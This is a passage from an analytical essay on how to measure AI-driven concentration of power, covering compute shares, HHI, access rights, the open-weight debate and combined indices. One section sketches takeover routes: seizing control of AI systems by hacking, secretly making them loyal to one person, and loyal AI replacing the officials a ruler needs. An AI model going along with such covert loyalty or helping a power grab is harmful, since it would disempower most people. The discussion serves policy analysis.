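The OECD handbook tests such choices on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking that uses indicators such as patents and internet access. Among 23 countries, the Netherlands ranked anywhere from 6th to 16th, depending on how the indicators were weighted and combined. The rankings were much more stable when the analysts used only weighted averages to combine the scores. The handbook concludes that a robust index is highly unlikely if its builders can't agree on how to combine the scores.

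Rankings of countries in AI depend on similar choices. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* ranks the United States tenth because it covers the whole AI economy, though it acknowledges that the country dominates frontier AI and compute. That scope might be reasonable for judging which countries turn AI into economic output, but the ranking would badly mislead someone who wanted to know which government could cut off other countries' compute.

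### Extreme concentration of power

Stead and Hobbs worry about extreme AI-driven power concentration, which is much worse than a concentrated market. They define it as a situation in which AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

| Part | Example | What compute and access figures can show | What they miss |
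|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | One developer builds up a lead in capability | Shares of compute, and how far rivals lag behind | Someone seizing control of existing AI systems |
| Disempowerment | A government uses AI for mass surveillance | How many people rely on each provider | Arrests, lost wages, rigged elections |
| Entrenchment | AI replaces the people a ruler needs | Whether one developer's lead keeps growing | Whose orders the AI systems follow |

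The figures are most useful for showing whether someone is acquiring power. If one company's share of compute and its lead in capability both grew for several years, that would be a warning sign. But someone could gain power almost instantly by hacking AI systems or secretly making them loyal to one person, and the figures on chips would give no warning. A government could also gain power by combining fairly ordinary AI with the security forces it already has.

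Epoch AI's estimates imply that Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned about 55% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Stead and Hobbs's figure is too high: they write that the three companies control over two-thirds, which is closer to the top three companies' share of all cloud computing.

Access figures are harder to interpret. A billion users might mean that many people benefit from AI, but wide use can also concentrate influence. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls the systems people rely on for information could influence what they believe. If most of the billion used the same chatbot, its developer would gain more of this influence. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how many sources each person uses and how much they trust the answers.

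*PowerBench* (2026), a test of language models, comes a little closer to measuring disempowerment. It tests how much a model helps users who want to shift power, but not whether they succeed. It also tests whether the model's help depends on who is asking, what language they use and whom the request affects.

Whether rulers can entrench themselves depends more on whose cooperation they need than on the number of chips. Heads of state have usually needed generals, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs fear that loyal AI systems could replace these people. We couldn't tell how close a country was to that point from the concentration of its chip market, even if it was very high. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail.

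### Does spreading AI spread power?

By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026. They argue that open-weight models increase competition and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories.

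Alex Gladstein applies a similar argument to political activists in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). A dissident who plans a protest with a downloaded model can keep her questions on her own computer, so an AI company can't pass them to the government. She also doesn't need a credit card or an account that someone could close.

This argument is least convincing on hardware. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't run the personal agents activists need. Larger models still need hardware that someone has to supply, so open weights can reduce the power of model developers without reducing the power of chip makers. Authoritarian governments can also download the same models.

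Competition among suppliers may not last either. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those in the railroad industry, unless regulators act first.

Other writers put more weight on who can take access away. Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that AI inequality is now mainly about who can produce AI rather than who can use it. A customer who could lose access at any time has a reason not to annoy the supplier, so the supplier may have influence even if it never closes an account.

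But people don't have to produce something to have secure access to it. Most people rely on electricity that they can't generate, and rules on disconnection can protect them. Legal rights could similarly protect access to AI. Owning a copy of a model doesn't remove dependence on developers, because they decide whether to release the next one. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia (he has since returned), Gladstein reports, industry insiders feared that the company's support for open weights might dwindle.

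A different view is that AI is safer with only a few developers because regulators can oversee them more easily. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because regulators can detect and count chips, sellers can withhold them, and very few companies make them. Even the open letter's signatories accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

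Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe a year is then about 5% with five holders and about 63% with 100.

That calculation assumes that a small holder can do as much damage as a large one. This may be roughly true if the danger is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But taking over a government might require far more compute than any of the 100 small holders has, in which case only the large holders could do it. Whether concentration is safer therefore depends a lot on which of these dangers is greater.

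The argument for having only a few developers is weakest where it assumes they will be held accountable. Five companies are easier to inspect than 100, but they may know more about AI than the inspectors and have enough political influence to weaken the rules.

Konwinski takes the risks of misuse seriously but thinks concentration is itself a danger. He writes that good intentions "are not a governance system". He wants many more researchers to have access to frontier models, because safety depends on people finding and correcting mistakes. He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale compute. He bases this idea on the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without asking a company's permission.

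The internet is an awkward example, since open protocols didn't prevent a few companies from dominating cloud computing. Konwinski also admits that a commons wouldn't match the budgets of the largest developers. A commons could still find those developers' mistakes, but it might not be able to replace their models if the developers withdrew them.

Researchers at the Decentralization Research Center are more optimistic about alternatives that don't match the frontier. They drew on 36 interviews and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives everywhere except in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. This is encouraging for people who don't need the newest model, but these alternatives aren't necessarily widely used.

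In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) objects to both sides of the industry's debate. This seems a fair objection to any proposal that changes how many companies supply AI but leaves those companies free to set every term.

### Two worlds with the same HHI

Imagine two worlds. In both, four companies each own a quarter of the compute, 60% of people use AI, and each company serves a quarter of those users.

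| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| HHI for compute | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| People who use AI | 60% | 60% |
| Notice before a company closes an account | None | Six months |
| Appeal to an independent tribunal | No | Yes |
| Time needed to move to another company | Six months | Six months |
| Longest gap in service | Six months | None |

In the first world, a company that disliked a newspaper's story could leave the paper without AI for six months. In the second, the newspaper could appeal, and it would have time to switch providers even if it lost. Neither the HHI nor the number of users distinguishes the two worlds.

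A combined index could distinguish the two worlds if it included the risk of losing access. Suppose it averages two scores from 0 to 100, one for that risk and one for concentration, measured by the HHI. Both worlds score 25 for concentration. If the first scores 90 for risk and the second scores 10, their averages are 57.5 and 17.5.

In a third hypothetical world, one company owns all the compute, but strict laws protect its customers. This world might score 100 for concentration and 15 for risk, which gives the same combined score of 57.5. The first world needs notice periods and a right of appeal, whereas the third already has strong rights but no second supplier if the company fails. A government that saw only the combined score couldn't tell which problem it had.

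Reporting control and access separately is more useful. The part on control would list who owns the compute, who uses it, and who could cut it off and how quickly. The part on access would give the number of users, the number who could get a guaranteed minimum, and their rights if a provider tried to drop them. Kim and colleagues' proposal is closer to this than its name suggests, because it would publish a profile of each actor and separate scores for each relationship.

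Supporters of combined indices reasonably argue, as the OECD handbook records, that a single number gets attention from the media, and therefore from policymakers, in a way that a long table doesn't. Publishing the total with its parts would keep most of that advantage. Readers of a two-part report also have to weigh the parts themselves, and some will quote only the half that suits them.

Getting the data is the harder problem. Many notice periods and appeal rights are in public laws and terms of service, but few customers know how long switching providers would take until they try. Regulators could ask hospitals, schools and public offices to run part of their work on a second provider for a week and report what failed.
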